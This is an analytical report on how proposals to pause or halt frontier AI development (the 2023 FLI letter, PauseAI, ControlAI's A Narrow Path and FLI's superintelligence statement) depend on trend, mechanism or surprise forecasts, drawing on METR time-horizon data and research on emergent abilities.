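# Forecasting assumptions behind proposals to pause or halt frontier AI development

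## Three kinds of forecast, and what a pause has to specify

Frontier AI models are general-purpose systems at or near the highest capability yet reached. Since 2023, campaigners, researchers and some of the companies that build these models have proposed stopping or slowing their development, mainly out of concern that further gains could bring abilities that people cannot control. The proposals differ widely in how long the restrictions would last. An open letter of March 2023 asked for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, later drafted an international treaty that would stop such work with no end date.

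The length of a proposed pause implies a forecast, even if the proposal doesn't state it. A six-month pause makes sense if the danger is close but hasn't arrived, and if people can do enough about it in that time to matter. The case for an indefinite pause rests on the belief that nobody can yet say when it would be safe to continue.

Three terms distinguish the proposals. A pause is a stop with a planned end, which may be a date or a condition. A halt has no planned end date. Pacing means slowing the growth of capabilities while development continues.

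### Trend, mechanism and surprise

The simplest way to justify a pause is to extrapolate a trend. A forecaster measures some ability across successive models, draws a line through the points and reads off when the line will cross a level that seems dangerous. The forecaster has to assume that whatever drives the trend will continue, but does not need to know what it is.

A mechanism-based forecast starts from a causal account, so it can predict a break from the trend. The usual example is AI that speeds up the research producing its own successors. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues moved their forecasts earlier because of evidence about how strongly this mechanism already operates. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate (anything from 1.3 to 3 times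 would not have surprised METR), with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. All the forecasters now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown.

The third justification, irreducible surprise, is a claim about the limits of forecasting. It covers outcomes to which nobody could have assigned a useful probability or date using the available data and theory. People can rely on it without thinking disaster is likely this year, as long as they think nobody would know if it were.

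### Black swans and dragon kings

Much of the vocabulary for surprise comes from the writer and former options trader Nassim Nicholas Taleb. In the *Prologue to The Black Swan*, he gives a black swan three attributes: nothing in the past convincingly points to its possibility, its impact is extreme, and people invent explanations afterwards that make it look predictable. He treats surprise as relative to what the observer knows. In the book's best-known illustration, a turkey is fed every day for a thousand days and grows more confident with each meal, until it is slaughtered, which is a black swan for the turkey but not for the butcher.

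This makes "black swan" an awkward label for an AI catastrophe. People have described such a catastrophe in public for years, so for them it lacks the first attribute, though they may be unable to foresee its date or the particular ability that causes it. Observers also differ in what they know. When METR examined Anthropic's research for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. A sudden jump in capability might therefore surprise the public much more than the company's staff. But the staff's advantage is limited, since METR also reported that Anthropic's own researchers were very unsure how to interpret the evidence. Irreducible surprise is the stricter idea because it requires that even the best-placed observer could not have known.

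The physicist Didier Sornette developed the opposing concept, the dragon king, in *Dragon-Kings, Black Swans and the Prediction of Crises* (2009). The sizes of many kinds of event follow a power law, a distribution with many small events, few large ones and no typical size. If the largest events belong to the same power law as the rest, nothing distinguishes them in advance. The chapter *Prediction* (2010) describes this black-swan view, in which a great earthquake is a small one that did not stop growing, and then rejects it. Dragon kings are outliers that do not fit the power law. Sornette found them in six kinds of data, including financial losses, epileptic seizures and the cracking of materials under strain. A special mechanism produces them, often near a tipping point, and an observer may be able to detect symptoms as the system approaches that point.

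*Mastering Uncertainty* (2025), a restatement of the theory, credits Sornette's group with warnings before the 2006 peak in American house prices and before major falls in Chinese shares. Those are successes if the group gave the warnings in advance, but a regulator would also want to know the number of false alarms. Sornette could identify outliers because there were many ordinary earthquakes and market falls to compare them with, but there is no similar record of past intelligence explosions. The warning signs for AI therefore have to come from theory about what the mechanism would look like as it starts, which makes them weaker evidence than a seismologist's or an economist's, though better than nothing.

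### Length, trigger and lifting condition

Any pause has three parts: a trigger (the event, date or measurement that starts it), a length, and a lifting condition (what must be true before the work may resume). If a proposal leaves one out, somebody will have to decide it later, probably under pressure.

A trend forecast, followed strictly, determines a pause's trigger, its length and the condition for resuming. The trigger is a date or a measured capability level somewhat below the dangerous one. The length depends on the rate of safety work. Suppose the trend will reach the dangerous level in T months and the remaining safety work will take S months. If S is less than T, no pause is necessary. If S is greater, the pause must last at least S minus T months and begin before the trend reaches the dangerous level. Developers may resume when the safety work is done. This calculation assumes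 that safety research continues at full speed during the pause, and that capabilities then resume growing from their previous level instead of jumping.

If a forecast is based on a mechanism, the pause should start when that mechanism takes hold. For example, if the worry is that AI will accelerate AI research, developers should stop when the acceleration becomes substantial, regardless of the date or the latest benchmark scores. The pause would then last until developers had brought the mechanism under control or shown that it fizzles out by itself, rather than for a set number of months. The difficulty is measuring the acceleration. Under a rule to stop when progress reaches twice its historical rate, METR's estimate for Anthropic would have been right at the threshold, with a plausible range extending above and below it.

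If the danger is expected to come as a surprise, it can't be dated, so a pause can't have an ordinary trigger. That leaves two policies. One is to stop early, well before any level that someone could plausibly call dangerous. The other is to continue but prepare to stop fast, with the legal powers and technical controls already in place, so that the response takes less time than the warning allows. The second is in the spirit of Taleb's advice to become robust to bad surprises rather than try to predict them. That policy fails if there is no warning, or if the first sign of the danger is the harm itself.

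A fixed-length pause is hard to justify if the danger could come by surprise. If people cannot predict from today's data and theory when the danger will arrive, they will not be able to in six months either, unless they use that time to improve the theory. The pause would have to last until understanding improved, and no one can schedule that. Taken strictly, then, the argument moves from supporting a pause towards supporting a halt.

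The argument also has a weakness. Because it doesn't depend on any probability, it applies equally well at every level of capability, including levels the world has already passed without disaster. Supporters can reply that the errors are unequal, because stopping too early forfeits some years of benefits and stopping too late may be irreversible. That is a serious reply, but weighing the risk against those lost years requires at least a rough probability, and anyone who supplies one is no longer treating the surprise as irreducible.

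### A trigger date from METR's time horizon

The best-known trend in this debate is METR's time horizon. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It has an AI agent attempt each task six times, then fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the human working time. The 50% time horizon is the human working time at which the curve gives the agent a 50% chance of success. It measures the difficulty of the work, not how long the AI runs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

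A government might decide to trigger a pause when the horizon reaches a working month, about 167 hours. The time until then is the number of doublings between today's horizon and 167 hours, multiplied by the doubling time. In May 2026 METR warned that its task suite could not give reliable measurements above 16 hours. Going from 16 hours to 167 takes 3.4 doublings, which is about 355 days if the horizon doubles every 105 days and about 720 days if it doubles every seven months, METR's original estimate.

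The starting point has since moved. On 20 November 2026, METR published an update with longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026), relaying reporting by The Information in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, writes that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If a work week is 40 hours, 2.1 doublings remain. At the new rate, the trigger is 226 days away, in early July 2027. At seven months per doubling, it is 439 days away, in early February 2028.

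So the doubling time alone moves the date by seven months, and it has changed over time. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) put it at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. Some of the change comes from how the doubling time is measured. When METR enlarged its task suite in January 2026, its estimate for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, while its estimate for the whole period stayed at about 196 (METR, 2026). The essay *METR Time Horizons*, written after that revision, predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) takes up a sizable share of computing budgets and can no longer grow so quickly. That prediction uses an argument about mechanisms to forecast a trend, and the two kinds of forecast often depend on each other in this way.

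The horizon is less certain than its rate of growth. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis while allowing for error in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the differences between individual human testers would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The table applies that factor to the 40-hour figure.

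| Horizon in November 2026 | Doublings to 167 hours | Days, doubling every 3.6 months | Days, doubling every 131 days | Days, doubling every seven months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 hours | 3.3 | 358 | 427 | 695 |
| 40 hours | 2.1 | 226 | 270 | 439 |
| 92 hours | 0.9 | 94 | 113 | 183 |

Counting from the date of METR's update, the trigger falls between late February 2027 and mid-October 2028. The dates in the corners of the table are less likely than those in the middle, but a legislator who wanted a single date would still have to choose one from the table.

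Other technical choices matter too. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) reported that correcting one statistical mistake had cut recent models' time horizons by up to 20%. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take humans 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Above 30 minutes, the relation between the time a task takes humans and its difficulty for AI is close to the straight line that METR assumes, which is mildly reassuring for an extrapolation that starts at 40 hours.

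These forecasts also have a small track record. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast the longest horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. Extrapolating the long-run trend gave somewhat less than 20 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the published median as 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. By early March, Claude Opus 4.6 had already been measured at about 12 hours (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 66), and Cotra considered the forecast much too conservative. The November figure of a work week is about one doubling above the long-run trend, although it comes from a different set of tasks. An error of one doubling in under a year is respectable for a technology forecast, but it is about as long as a six-month pause.

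The forecast of when AI development will reach the trigger level also affects how long a pause has to last. Suppose the missing safety work needs twelve months. If the trigger level is 226 days (7.4 months) away, the pause has to last at least 4.6 months. If it is 439 days (14.4 months) away, the work finishes in time and there is no case for a pause.

None of this shows that 167 hours is the right level. A working month is a convenient amount of human labour, but the curve doesn't show that AI becomes hazardous at that point. The right level depends on which risk the pause is meant to prevent. Someone attacking computer networks can try many times and needs to succeed only once, so a 50% success rate may be far more than enough. A company that wants to hand its research over to AI needs much higher reliability, on work that is less tidy than METR's tasks. METR expects horizons across all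 economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude.

Results on untidy work show how much the choice matters. METR's update included a task in which models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), by the investor Ramez Naam, compares extrapolations of METR's chart with OpenAI's and Google's data on tasks inside their own companies. It puts the extrapolated horizons, at 80% success, at 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if both horizons doubled every 3.6 months, a trigger tied to real work would come some 18 months after one tied to the benchmark. Naam finds that the real-work horizon is growing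 more slowly, which would make the gap longer. The comparison is open to dispute. Naam discusses several objections, including that some of the internal tasks may be impossible and that Anthropic may be well ahead of both companies. Still, a law that specified only "a one-month time horizon" would leave room to argue for more than a year about whether AI had reached it.

### Classifying real proposals

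Actual proposals mix the three justifications. A company might take its threshold from a trend, explain it by a mechanism, and add a safety margin because it expects surprises. This is fine as long as some forecast supports each setting of the pause. It becomes a problem when a proposal argues for stopping because it expects surprises, but has no forecast to support the length of the pause.

A reader can test which forecast a proposal depends on by changing the forecast and checking whether the proposal would have to change too. If the doubling time went from four months to eight, a pause based on a trend should start later, and might become shorter or unnecessary. A pause based on a mechanism should not change unless the measurement of that mechanism does. If no change in the doubling time or the measurement would alter a proposal, it is based on surprise, even if it opens with a chart of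 a steep trend.

This report classifies each case by the proposal's text, which often differs from what its writers believe. People with very different expectations sign the same open letter, and an organisation whose staff expect superhuman AI within two years may still publish a plan that would make as much sense if it were twenty years away. A government that adopted the plan would be bound by its written trigger and lifting condition, not by its writers' private forecasts.

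## The 2023 open letter: six months for models beyond GPT-4

The earliest case is the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March. The institute (FLI) is a nonprofit, founded in 2014, that tries to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale harm. When the letter came out, Kahn (2023) reported in Fortune that it had more than 1,100 signatories, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. By 5 May it had 27,565.

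FLI asked all AI labs to immediately pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors. If the labs could not arrange this quickly, FLI said, governments should impose a moratorium. Other AI research could continue, and FLI wanted it to focus on making existing systems safer, more accurate and easier to interpret.

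Nine days later, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). It explained that the pause would apply to a very small pool of developers and would not affect products already on the market. In response to the objection that nobody knew what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant, FLI said that the total computation in a training run is a good proxy for a model's power, so a pause could cover all runs above some threshold, though it didn't propose a figure.

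The pause was therefore to start with the letter itself and last at least six months. FLI was less clear about what would end it. Labs and independent experts were to use the time to write shared safety protocols, overseen by outside auditors, that would make AI systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". FLI also wrote that people should develop powerful systems only once they are confident that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable. But it never said that training had to stay stopped until somebody met either standard. A lab could have waited until late September 2023, resumed training without any protocols and claimed to have complied. If labs did have to meet the standards first, the pause might never have ended, because nobody in 2023 knew how to show that a frontier model was safe beyond a reasonable doubt.

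### Where six months came from

Neither document bases the six months on a forecast. The FAQ's only argument about length is that six months is too short for other countries to catch up. This supports a maximum length, but FLI would have needed to estimate how long the work to be done during the pause would take in order to set a minimum. It conceded that the governance measures it wanted would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months".

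Under the rule in the previous section, a pause must last at least S minus T months, where S is the time the safety work needs and T is the time until the danger arrives. By asking for an immediate stop, FLI treated T as close to zero. If the safety work includes the governance measures, S was more than six months by FLI's own account, so a six-month pause was too short on its own assumptions, unless "at least" was meant to allow for a longer one.

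FLI's hopes for the six months were mostly political. It wrote in its FAQ that the letter and the proposed pause could help channel the political will for slower reforms. In *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact* (Albergotti, 2023), FLI's president, Max Tegmark, said he had never expected an immediate pause and mainly wanted people to feel safe discussing a slowdown. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter*, valued the six months almost entirely as a symbol and a precedent. Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, writing in *Communications of the ACM*, interviewed or surveyed 37 signatories and found that many had neither expected a pause nor advocated one. FLI most likely chose a period long enough to attract attention and short enough for a company to consider, though this is an inference.

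### The letter's two forecasts

FLI supported its request with two claims about where AI was going. The first was that AI systems were becoming "human-competitive at general tasks". FLI cited a paper on early experiments with GPT-4 and OpenAI's technical report on the same model. It described a trend but gave neither a rate of progress nor a date by which systems would become dangerous.

Second, FLI claimed that nobody, including the developers, could understand, predict or reliably control these systems, and described a race towards "ever-larger unpredictable black-box models with emergent capabilities".

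The letter's request would not have had to change if progress in 2023 had been half as fast, because the next model would have been just as unpredictable whenever it came. By the test in the previous section, the letter therefore rests on surprise, and a fixed-length pause is a poor fit for that assumption. FLI wanted more work on interpretability, which might have made the next model easier to predict, but it didn't make resumption depend on the results.

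The claim of surprise was at least one that researchers could test, because "emergent" already had a technical meaning.

### Emergent abilities and the choice of metric

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could predict it just by extrapolating from the smaller ones. They plotted published test results against the number of arithmetic operations used in training. In eight examples from five families of models, scores stayed near the level of random guessing as models grew, then rose sharply.

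In a test of arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers, GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training computation. Scores then jumped at about 2 × 10²² operations, in a model with 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Google's LaMDA needed about 10²³ operations to make a similar jump. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, models trained with about 10²² operations or fewer did no better than guessing, while those trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ scored far higher.

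One of the eight examples directly concerns whether developers can predict their own systems. GPT-3 failed a test of word meanings called Word in Context, and its developers suggested that the cause might be the model's architecture or training objective. Google later trained PaLM, a model of the same general design, with about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations. PaLM scored above chance, so the problem with GPT-3 was its size.

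Wei and colleagues also pointed out a weakness in this evidence. On six of the tasks, they checked a finer measure, the probability a model gave to the correct answer, and found that it improved even among small models whose scores were flat. But they could not tell from this at what size the scores would jump.

Five weeks after FLI's letter, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo's *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* offered a general explanation for apparent jumps in models' abilities. Some scoring methods make steady improvement look sudden. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer and a model gets each digit right independently with probability p. The chance of a completely correct answer is then p⁵. As p rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the share of completely correct answers goes from 3% to 17% to 59%, while the average number of wrong digits falls evenly from 2.5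 to 1.5 to 0.5.

In their mathematical version, a model's error per token (a word or part of a word) falls as a power of its number of parameters, N. The probability of getting one token right is then p = exp(−(N/c)^α), where c and α are constants and α is negative. The probability of getting all L tokens of an answer right is about p^L, so the apparent jump is sharper for longer answers.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on GPT-3 models with two tasks, multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. When they counted wrong digits instead of scoring each answer as right or wrong, the same outputs showed smooth improvement. When they added more test questions, even the small models scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, they found possible emergence under at most 5 of its 39 preferred metrics. Two all-or-nothing metrics accounted for more than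 92% of the abilities that an earlier survey had labelled emergent. They also made image models appear to have emergent abilities by scoring them just as harshly.

Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023) contrasted this result with FLI's letter. Schaeffer said in it that if artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at almost any task) emerges, "we should be able to see it coming".

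That goes further than the experiments do. Schaeffer and colleagues found smooth curves for abilities that had already appeared, but a forecaster has to know in advance which curve to watch and what value on it means danger. All-or-nothing scores are also often the ones that matter. A program with one wrong line may not run, and an attack on a computer network fails if its last step does. In the arithmetic example, a regulator would have had plenty of warning from tracking single digits but little from tracking completed sums.

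### What later work found

The metric explanation has held up in part. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) objects that the Brier score, one of the smooth metrics, can improve when a model has learned nothing useful. On a multiple-choice test with four options, each correct equally often, a model that always puts all its confidence in the first option scores 1.5. A model that spreads its confidence evenly gets a better score, 0.75, though neither has learned anything about the questions. Smooth improvement in such a score may hide the point at which a model starts to tell right answers from wrong ones.

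Forecasts can also fail without a sudden jump. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) re-examined 46 tasks and found that only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably with scale. Some of the others jumped, and the rest were noisy, showed no trend, got worse, or changed direction. By contrast, developers can forecast training loss, a model's average error in predicting text, well. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reviews evidence that this loss tracks a model's abilities as long as the training data stay the same, but developers change their data between models.

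Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found that chance plays a large part in whether a model acquires a capability. They trained small models to add long numbers, starting from hundreds of random starting points. Some models learned to add numbers longer than any in their training data and others failed, with few in between. As models grew, the share of successes rose gradually, but the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success. The split remained when they used a continuous measure of error. It also appeared when they partly reset a language model with half a billion parameters in 80 different ways and retrained it on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. Some copies scored near zero on MMLU, while others scored at or above the 25% expected from guessing. With a model three times the size, all the copies reached roughly 25%.

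This partly supports FLI. Researchers usually plot one training run at each model size, so a skill can seem to appear suddenly because one run happened to succeed. But a forecaster could use a gradually rising probability of success, so the surprise isn't irreducible. Estimating that probability takes many runs, however, which Zhao and colleagues call prohibitively expensive for large models.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, investigated what changes inside a model when its ability jumps. They used models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten random starting points for each size. The probability a model gave the right answer stayed very low, then rose sharply between one saved copy of the model and the next. This jump came at different times in different runs, and earlier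 on average in larger models. It coincided with new attention patterns, which determine the earlier words a model draws on when it predicts the next one. When the researchers copied the new patterns into the copy saved just before the jump, it gained most of the ability.

If researchers could watch such patterns form in a frontier model, they might get the kind of early symptom Sornette looks for before a dragon king. That is a long way off, since the models tested are tiny and each test was a single prompt. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all. It is still unclear which of the other jumps reflect a real change in a model's internal mechanisms.

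FLI's word "unpredictable" was about right for particular abilities but too broad for AI progress as a whole. Forecasts of METR's time horizon have been reasonably accurate. Forecasts of particular abilities, such as deception, have been much worse, and a government deciding on a pause cares most about those abilities.

### The overhang objection

Nora Belrose argued in *AI pause will likely backfire*, a September 2023 essay, that a pause could cause the jump its supporters feared. Unused potential, or overhang, would build up while development was stopped. FLI did not ask for a halt to hardware research, so chips would keep improving. If the computing power that a given sum buys doubles every 2.5 years, it grows 16-fold in ten years and 256-fold in twenty. If the pause ended all at once, developers could use all of that added computing power in their next models. Belrose expected progress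 to be gradual unless a pause disrupted it, citing the finding that emergent abilities are a product of the metrics.

The size of the jump depends on the length of the pause. At Belrose's rate, six months of better chips add only 15%. A less favourable assumption is that companies keep buying chips as fast during the pause as they did before it. If the computation used in the largest training runs grows four- to fivefold a year, it grows 2 to 2.2 times in six months (the square root of the annual growth).

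| Length of pause | Better chips only (doubling every 2.5 years) | Training computation growing fourfold a year | Training computation growing fivefold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | 1.15 times | 2 times | 2.2 times |
| One year | 1.3 times | 4 times | 5 times |
| Two years | 1.7 times | 16 times | 25 times |

Developers were already taking bigger steps than the ones in the first row, so if a doubling of computation is dangerous, ordinary development was already more dangerous. Google trained its 540-billion-parameter PaLM with about ten times as much computation as the 62-billion-parameter version. The 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 model used about thirteen times as much as the 13-billion-parameter one.

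Better algorithms would add to the jump, because FLI's proposed pause allowed researchers to keep improving training methods on smaller models. If those methods tripled the effectiveness of each unit of computation every year (an illustrative figure), the six-month jump in effective compute would be a factor of 3.5 to 3.9, still smaller than the step between the two PaLM models.

How a pause ends matters as much as its length. In the letter, FLI endorsed OpenAI's suggestion that the most advanced developers at some point agree to limit the growth of computation used for new models. If such a limit held growth after the pause to its earlier rate, computation would not jump and the six-month delay would be permanent. Belrose expected politics to make the end of a pause abrupt or haphazard, and thought that even a gradual end would leave hardware improving faster than it otherwise would have.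 This worry is reasonable for a pause of many years, in which chips might improve 16-fold, but it has little force against a six-month pause.

Supporters can also reply that catching up only takes developers to where they would have been without a pause. They lose the experience of the models in between, but they gain six months of safety work. Whether that is a good trade depends on whether the danger comes mainly from how capable a model is or from how far it is ahead of the last one people studied. It also depends on how useful the safety work is. Belrose expected it to be poor, because researchers would have nothing stronger than GPT-4 to test their ideas on, and argued that safety research before GPT-3 had achieved little for the same reason. That would be a serious problem in a long pause. In March 2023, however, GPT-4 was only days old and researchers had hardly begun to study it.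 (The best moment for a pause is the subject of Bostrom's timing model, in a later section.)

### No pause, and the view from late 2026

No lab paused. In *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), the Future of Life Institute (FLI) pointed to a stronger draft of the EU's AI law, hearings in the US Congress and polls showing public concern. But Gary Marcus, a psychologist who had signed the letter, noted that no new laws had passed and that no major company had committed to transparency about its training data. A year after the letter, FLI co-founder Anthony Aguirre wrote in *The Pause Letter* (2024) that the companies had if anything sped up. He could by then list a US executive order, a declaration by 28 countries at Britain's AI summit and the European Parliament's vote for the AI Act. The letter did well at starting a debate, which is what Tegmark said he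 had wanted.

FLI's leaders continued to combine forecasts based on trends with warnings that dangerous AI could arrive unexpectedly. In September 2023 Tegmark told Albergotti that the latest prediction for AGI was 2026, with superintelligence expected within a year after that. He also compared AI companies to drivers speeding towards a cliff in thick fog, with nobody knowing exactly where the edge is. A predicted date and an unknown one support different policies, because someone who trusts the prediction can wait until 2025 to pause development.

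Whether the 2026 date was right depends on what counts as AGI. If AGI means AI that can replace the best human AI researchers, the forecasters quoted in the previous section now think it will likely arrive in 2027. The prediction would then be about a year early, a small error compared with that of most experts in 2020, who by Tegmark's account thought AGI was decades away.

METR's time horizon gives a rough check on "human-competitive". Counting back from 40 hours in November 2026, at doubling times of 131 and 196 days, gives the best models of March 2023 a horizon of about 2 to 21 minutes. FLI's phrase was fair for tasks that take a person a few minutes, but premature for most jobs. At those rates, a six-month pause would have held the horizon back by 0.9 to 1.4 doublings. If developers had not caught up afterwards, models would have reached 40-hour tasks in May 2027 instead of November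 2026.

As a trend forecast, the letter came far too early. Developers have been training models beyond GPT-4 for 44 months without the loss of control that FLI feared, so T was at least 44 months. A six-month pause would have been necessary only if the safety work needed at least 50 months, and even then the pause could have started years later. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who now favours slowing down, said in 2026 that a pause had made little sense in 2023.

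The argument from surprise is harder to refute by pointing to the absence of a catastrophe, since that shows only that models have not yet reached the dangerous point. But the argument would have equally justified a limit at each of GPT-4's successors.

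## Stopping because the danger cannot be dated: PauseAI, A Narrow Path and the superintelligence statement

The 2023 letter argued from the risk of surprise but asked for a pause of only six months. Three later proposals fit that argument better, because each would hold development back for decades or until people know it is safe. PauseAI, a campaign group, wants a treaty to stop the training of more powerful models. ControlAI, a nonprofit, wants 20 years in which no one builds superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at almost every mental task). FLI wants governments to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and the public supports it.

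### PauseAI's treaty

PauseAI (2025) called for a temporary pause in training the strongest general-purpose models, to last until people know how to make them safe and keep them "under democratic control". The pause would cover any model with more than 10¹² parameters, more than 10²⁵ operations of training computation, or an expected score above 86% on the MMLU exam. A developer would have to guarantee a model's safety before training it. An earlier version, PauseAI (2024), had used GPT-4's capabilities as the limit, and GPT-4 scored about 86% on MMLU, so the limit hardly changed. Developers had reached it before either version appeared, so the pause would start as soon as the treaty took effect.

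PauseAI calls its pause temporary but sets no length. It accepts that nobody may ever solve the alignment problem (how to make AI reliably do what people intend), and in that case it would never allow such training. PauseAI (2026) adds that a large enough coalition of countries could veto the deployment of a superhuman system even if it was safe.

PauseAI's *Why we might have superintelligence sooner than most think*, written when Claude 3 was Anthropic's newest model, contains all three kinds of forecast. It describes a trend of compounding improvements in chips, data and algorithms. It also describes a mechanism, the "Ilya threshold", at which AI becomes better at AI research than Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, and might start to improve itself. But PauseAI bases its case for stopping immediately on uncertainty instead. It argues that no one knows when AI will reach the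 threshold, so people must act on "the small chance that we could be months away".

More than two years have passed since then, which is only weak evidence against the argument. PauseAI cited one estimate of a 15% chance of AGI in 2024, and an event with a 15% chance usually doesn't happen. But a campaigner can repeat the claim every month, and PauseAI never explained how many uneventful months would make the chance too small to act on.

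Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, a separate organisation, says explicitly that the date doesn't matter. In *Enough about AI timelines*, she argues that most new forecasts should not change what a campaigner does, and that a pause is a good request because it does not depend on how far AI has advanced since GPT-4. By the test in the first section, this makes the pause a proposal based on surprise. One commenter objected that most people who would have to act, including those in governments, do not yet share Elmore's view of the danger, and that forecasts have helped persuade them.

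PauseAI's political strategy is in tension with this argument. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, da Rui and Fournes call the pause "an instrument, not our end goal". They expect a treaty to become possible after some triggering event, and say the movement must be ready for it. This is a sensible account of how politics works, but if the danger may come without warning, there may be no such event until it is too late.

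### Where the 20 years come from

ControlAI's *A Narrow Path* (2024) proposes that countries immediately adopt laws to prevent superintelligence for 20 years, then build international institutions strong enough to survive rivalry between states. Researchers would then develop the science needed to build powerful AI that stays under human control. AI development that doesn't lead towards superintelligence could continue throughout.

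ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, explained the 20-year figure in a Future of Life Institute Podcast interview, *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*. Miotti called it "a forcing function" because a definite number lets planners ask whether a set of measures would hold for that long. The figure reflects how slowly governments act, how long it takes to build institutions and a new science, and people's habit of underestimating such projects. Miotti thought the work might take less than 20 years, but said that people who know how institutions are built tend to think it would take more.

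The 20-year figure therefore comes from a rough forecast about institutions and science, not AI. It does not estimate each part of the work separately. Miotti separately expected superintelligence in three to 15 years. The low figure came from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and the high one allowed for a slowdown in current methods. On that forecast, a 20-year ban on building superintelligence would delay it by five to 17 years. In the first section's formula, S is 20 years and T is between three and 15. ControlAI wants to start now because it does not know which end of that range is right.

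*A Narrow Path* also explains the purpose of a pause better than the 2023 letter does. Miotti argues that scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the resources used to train it, are observations without a theory behind them. Developers know that ten times the computation will give a stronger model, but not which abilities it will have. ControlAI wants a science that measures intelligence the way thermometers measure temperature, so that people can predict what a system will do before they build it. Such a science would remove the ignorance that justifies the pause. The thermometer comparison suggests that developing it could take a long time, however, since more than a century passed between the first crude thermometers and Fahrenheit's scale.

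ControlAI's later plan, *The Direct Institutional Plan*, would ban superintelligence and its precursors, which include automated AI research and hacking. Developers may have passed both limits already. METR attributed most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI, and Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, notes that Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from wide release in April because of its ability to attack computer systems. A law based on this plan could restrict existing models as soon as it took effect.

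Miotti's 2026 essay sets no length for the prohibition. It forecasts that better algorithms and chips could within a few years let developers build superintelligence with too few resources for anyone to monitor. That trend is a good reason to hurry, but it also makes a 20-year ban harder to enforce. At Belrose's rate of chip improvement, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $3.9 million in 20 years. If better algorithms also halved the computation needed every two years (an illustrative rate), it would cost about $3,800. PauseAI foresees the same problem and suggests limits on publishing new training methods and on improving chips, which would affect far more than a few AI companies.

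### The superintelligence statement

The Future of Life Institute launched its *Statement on Superintelligence* on 22 October 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). By July 2026 it had 71,390 signatures. The signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence that would last at least until there is both "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in".

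The prohibition would begin immediately and has no set length, but it is less clear what it would stop. The introduction to the statement describes superintelligence as significantly outperforming all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, while Hardin (2026) writes "most" in FLI's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. AI might meet the looser definition years before the stricter one, and a developer could not tell from either definition which training run to cancel.

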